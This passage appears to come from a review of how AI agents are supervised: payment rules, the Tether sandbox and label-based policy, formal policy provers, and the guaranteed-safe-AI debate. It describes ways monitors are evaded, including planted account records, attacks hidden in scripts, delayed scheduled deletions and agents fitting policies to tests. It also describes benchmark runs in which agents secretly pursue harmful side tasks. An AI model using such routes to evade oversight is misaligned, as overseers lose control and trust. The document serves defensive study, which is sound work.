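A more specific payment rule worked better. It fired only if the payee had never appeared in the customer's earlier account data, which cut false alarms in the banking runs from 44% to 24%, though detection also fell from 79.2% to 70.0%. An attacker could defeat this rule by planting one line that looked like an account record. The rule then passed 94% of the payments it had previously flagged. Kekatos and colleagues fixed this by trusting a payee only if the name appeared in the reply to a lookup the agent had made. After that, none of the planted lines worked, and the other rates didn't change.

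But these improvements relied on someone knowing enough about banking to see that past payees are safer than new ones, and knowing which tool returns past payees. Nobody has worked out the equivalent for a tool that has just been added.

The five rules also did badly on R-Judge, a set of agent records that people have labelled safe or unsafe. They fired on 16.3% of the safe records and only 23.6% of the unsafe ones, because most of the unsafe cases involved what the agent said, such as bad advice, rather than the kind of action it took.

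### Rehearsing a command

The main alternative is to supervise effects. A supervisor can't tell from the name `tidy.py` what the script will do, but it can run the script somewhere harmless and find out. Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026), in *Tether*, describe a system of this kind from Google DeepMind. It handles each shell command in four steps:

1. Tether runs the command on a temporary layer above the real files, so that any changes stay in the layer. A proxy holds outgoing network requests.
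2. It records the program's system calls, which are requests to the operating system to open a file, start another program or contact a website.
3. It translates the system calls into eleven kinds of abstract action, such as reading, copying and uploading.
4. A policy engine checks the abstract actions. If it permits them all, Tether saves the changes and forwards the requests. Otherwise it discards them.

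The policy relies on labels. Every file *f* has a label σ(*f*), such as Public or Sensitive, and the agent has a label *T* for the most sensitive thing it has read so far. Writing ⊔ for the stricter of two labels, and leaving out some details, the main rules are:

```
read f:       T becomes T ⊔ σ(f)
write f:      σ(f) becomes σ(f) ⊔ T
copy f to g:  σ(g) becomes σ(f)
upload f:     allowed only if T ⊔ σ(f) is Public
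```

Suppose an agent uploads a harmless status report to GitHub, a site for sharing code. It then overwrites the report with a company's confidential inventory and runs the same upload command. Tether allows the first upload and blocks the second, because the report's label has changed from Public to Sensitive. Tether would still block the second upload if the agent had passed the inventory through several temporary files, because every copy keeps the label. A filter that examined only the text of the command could not tell the two uploads apart.

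This greatly reduces the need for a hand-written action model. A shield needs *f*(*s*, *a*), the set of states that might follow an action, and nobody could write that set down for every program a shell can run. Tether observes what happened after the action, so people only need to describe the operating system's calls, which change far less often than programs do. Tether can't reconstruct exactly how data moved inside a program, so it is cautious. If a script reads one file and then writes another, Tether treats the second as containing data from the first.

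The policy engine is written in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. Sistla and colleagues proved seven properties of their 24-rule policy. One is that an agent that starts without secret data never gets any into its working memory, however many actions it takes. The proofs cover the abstract actions but don't establish that system calls are translated into them correctly, so the researchers tested the translation separately, partly by having Gemini 3.8 Flash try to get past the system. Gemini's success rate fell from 40% to 0% over three versions of Tether. One gap it exposed involved hard links, which give a single file two names.

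### What Tether caught and what it can't see

Sistla and colleagues replayed recorded runs from two benchmarks for agents that write software and manage computers. In some of the runs, the agent was secretly pursuing a harmful side task. For comparison, they tested Auto Mode, a feature of the coding agent Claude Code in which a language model judges each command:

| Supervisor | Attacks blocked (of 344) | Harmless runs interrupted (of 1,590) |
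|---|---|---|
| Tether | 100% | 4.7% |
| Auto Mode, default settings | 91.6% | 9.7% |
| Auto Mode, given Tether's policy | 89.2% | 3.5% |

Auto Mode missed attacks hidden inside scripts because it judged the scripts from the command line. Tether's false alarms were often reasonable, since 50 of the 74 involved unrequested edits to protected files. Another 17 came from agents that had read secret or sensitive files, typically by searching a whole folder, which opens every file in it. Tether can't determine whether the agent needed the contents.

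The perfect score covers only attacks in which Tether could trace every action. According to Sistla and colleagues, 28.2% of the runs in the first benchmark and 22.1% in the second would require judging content, such as whether a change to a program is malicious. Banning all background processes and database connections would let Tether intercept another 36.3% in the first and 71.5% in the second. If these shares refer to all the attacks that the researchers could replay, the perfect score applies to about a third of the attacks in the first benchmark and 6% in the second.

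The policy may also suit these benchmarks unusually well, because the researchers refined it by running it on benchmark recordings. Even a low false-alarm rate is a problem when attacks are rare. If one run in 1,000 is an attack, a false-alarm rate of 4.7% means about 47 false alarms for every attack.

The blind spots matter a great deal for the database agent, because Tether can detect that a script has connected to a database but can't trace what a query does there. The table is in the database server, outside the temporary layer, so Tether can't undo a deletion after forwarding it. Blocking every connection would be safe, but the agent couldn't do its job. The queries therefore still need their own action model, which is hard to write.

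Tether also misses delayed effects. It stops tracing when the main command ends, so it would never observe a deletion that the script had scheduled for midnight. It has to block the scheduling itself. For the email, Tether could establish that the agent had read sensitive data before sending anything, but it couldn't tell whether the email was misleading, because misleading and honest emails produce the same system calls.

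### Proving what an agent may touch

A supervisor can also limit an agent's permissions without finding out what each program does. OpenShell, a sandbox from NVIDIA, checks which program is making a request, the address it contacts, and the request's method and path. NVIDIA says that an agent that reaches a limit can propose a change to the policy, and the user decides whether to accept it. Agents that run for days could propose many changes, and the user may not notice everything that a broadly worded one would permit.

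Watson (2026), in *What we have learned applying formal methods to control AI agents*, introduces NVIDIA's answer to this problem, a policy prover. The operator sets a boundary, and a logic solver compares the proposed policy with it:

```
is there an action x such that
the proposed policy allows x and the boundary forbids x?
```

If no such action exists, the new permissions stay inside the boundary. If one does, NVIDIA says the prover identifies it. Suppose the database agent asks for access to a backup service to upload files, but its proposed rule covers every kind of request to that address. The solver could return a deletion request as an example of what else the rule would allow. The reviewer can understand that example at a glance without reading the policy or trusting the agent's explanation.

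Testing a policy on examples is less reliable than formal proof, especially when an agent wrote the policy. Google's *Securing the agentic era* (2026) warns that an agent can fit a policy to the existing tests, so that it fails on inputs they don't cover. Google's remedy is a framework similar to OpenShell's prover, but for another policy language. Both use the Z3 solver.

The proof covers only the permissions that the prover models, and the boundary itself may allow too much. Sistla and colleagues add that OpenShell's checks consider one action at a time, so they can miss permissions that are dangerous only in combination. AWS Greenlight looks for such combinations by searching through sequences of calls. In November 2026, *Cedar as the policy language in OpenShell* (Raman, 2026) announced a move to Cedar, AWS's policy language. One reason was that comparisons between Cedar policies are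 decidable, meaning that a procedure exists that always reaches an answer. Another was that Cedar offers a route to rules about the order of events.

For short scripts, a solver can sometimes prove what the script will do. In an example from ClauZ3, a small open-source project, a user wants to pay a card bill but spend no more than $500. The agent writes a program that looks up the balance and pays the smaller of that amount and $500. ClauZ3 proves that every branch stays within the limit and touches only the named account. The user approves these guarantees rather than the code, and the program runs only after that approval. This removes the need for a rehearsal, but somebody still has to specify what the payment function does.

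### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) proposes a far more ambitious use of the same components. It calls an AI system guaranteed safe if the system comes with a quantitative safety guarantee, which may be a proof or an upper limit on the probability of a violation. Three components produce the guarantee. A world model describes how the system's environment behaves, a safety specification states what must hold, and a verifier establishes that the system satisfies the specification according to the world model. A shield for the database is a small example, with the action model as its world model. The dispute is about whether anyone could build these components for an agent that can do almost anything.

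The obvious objection is that an adequate world model is infeasible. To guarantee that an email does no harm, the model would have to predict what the email's readers will believe and do. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* partly answers this objection by proposing that the model need only include the effects relevant to the specification, overestimating them where possible.

It is hard to judge in advance what will be relevant. PocketOS found this when a token it had created for web domains could also delete storage volumes. But overestimating the possible outcomes can make a shield block every action. For example, a cautious model of an email's readers would have to include almost any reaction, so the shield would probably block the email.

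One reply is that narrow domains are enough. The results from Hong and colleagues support this for airline and in-car agents, where most of the rules became simple checks. But this reply doesn't defend the full proposal, because it gives up general-purpose agents, for which the same review found no benchmark with checkable rules covering all of the agent's tasks. Tether suggests a partial solution. An agent's tasks may be open-ended, but it acts through a narrow channel, because every program on a machine has to use the same operating system to reach files and networks. Guarantees about that channel can cover theft and destruction of data without a model of the agent's purposes.

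Another reply is that AI can help build the models. Language models already write action models that do well on test problems, and proofs have become much easier to produce. This reply is convincing for databases and operating systems, where engineers can compare the model with the real system, but much less so for people's reactions to an email, which nobody can replay under controlled conditions. The AI that writes an action model could also share a blind spot with the supervised agent, particularly if both are versions of the same language model.

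Even if proofs become easier to produce, they won't automatically be used where safety needs them. *July-October 2025 Progress in Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025), an issue of a newsletter that follows the field, cautions that investment in formal methods doesn't improve AI security by default. A later issue, *Can we secure AI with formal methods* (2025), announces that the newsletter will now focus explicitly on AI security. The 2026 systems fit that more modest aim, since they prove properties of permissions and file labels, not of the world at large.

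The disagreement is largely about which harms matter most. The case for guarantees is strong if the worst an agent can do is steal data, delete it or spend money, because those actions pass through channels whose effects engineers can describe. But the effects of persuading people or giving them dangerous knowledge depend on human minds, which no one has shown how to model well enough for a proof.

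### Referring the rest to a person or a model

Few designers expect symbolic rules to settle every case, so a hybrid supervisor decides the cases it can and refers the rest to a person or a second language model. For the database agent, it could apply the backup rule to the deletion and do a trial run of the parts of the script that don't touch the database. It could check the email's recipients and attachments, then ask a person to read the text.

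*LLM Agentic System Safety Requires Hybrid Alignment* argues that neither neural nor symbolic components are sufficient on their own. Its example is a rule against helping with weapons production. A user might gather the necessary information in harmless-looking pieces over many conversations. A language model may be able to recognise a dangerous combination, but it lacks access to the earlier conversations. A symbolic memory system can store all the pieces but can't judge whether they are dangerous together. The user could therefore get the information even if both components worked as designed. The remedy is to have the memory supply its record to the model and to train the model to request it.

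A learned judge can also supply labels for symbolic rules. Sistla and colleagues suggest pairing Tether with trusted classifiers that predict abstract actions. For example, a classifier might label a change to a program as sabotage, and a fixed rule would then block it. The guarantee would depend on the classifier being right.

The supervisor needs some way to decide which cases to refer, and the agent's own confidence may be a poor guide. Zheng and colleagues tested small open models that proposed infrastructure operations, such as restarting a job, in a simulator, and found that confidence barely distinguished safe proposals from unsafe ones. About 87% of the proposals fell in the highest of ten confidence bands. Facts that a program can check are more dependable triggers, for instance that a tool is new, that no rule covers the call, or that nobody could undo the action.

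Referring everything to a person wouldn't solve the problem either. The UT Austin slides also list as a misunderstanding the idea that an agent is safer the more often it asks for permission. At Tether's false-alarm rate, an organisation would get about 47 unnecessary questions a day from 1,000 daily runs, and whoever answers them may soon approve out of habit. Rehearsing a script first could at least make the question about it easier to answer. Instead of "Run `tidy.py`?", the supervisor could ask whether the script may delete three named files and send a fourth to an outside address. A rehearsal can't do the same for the email, so its reader has to know what the backup lacks.
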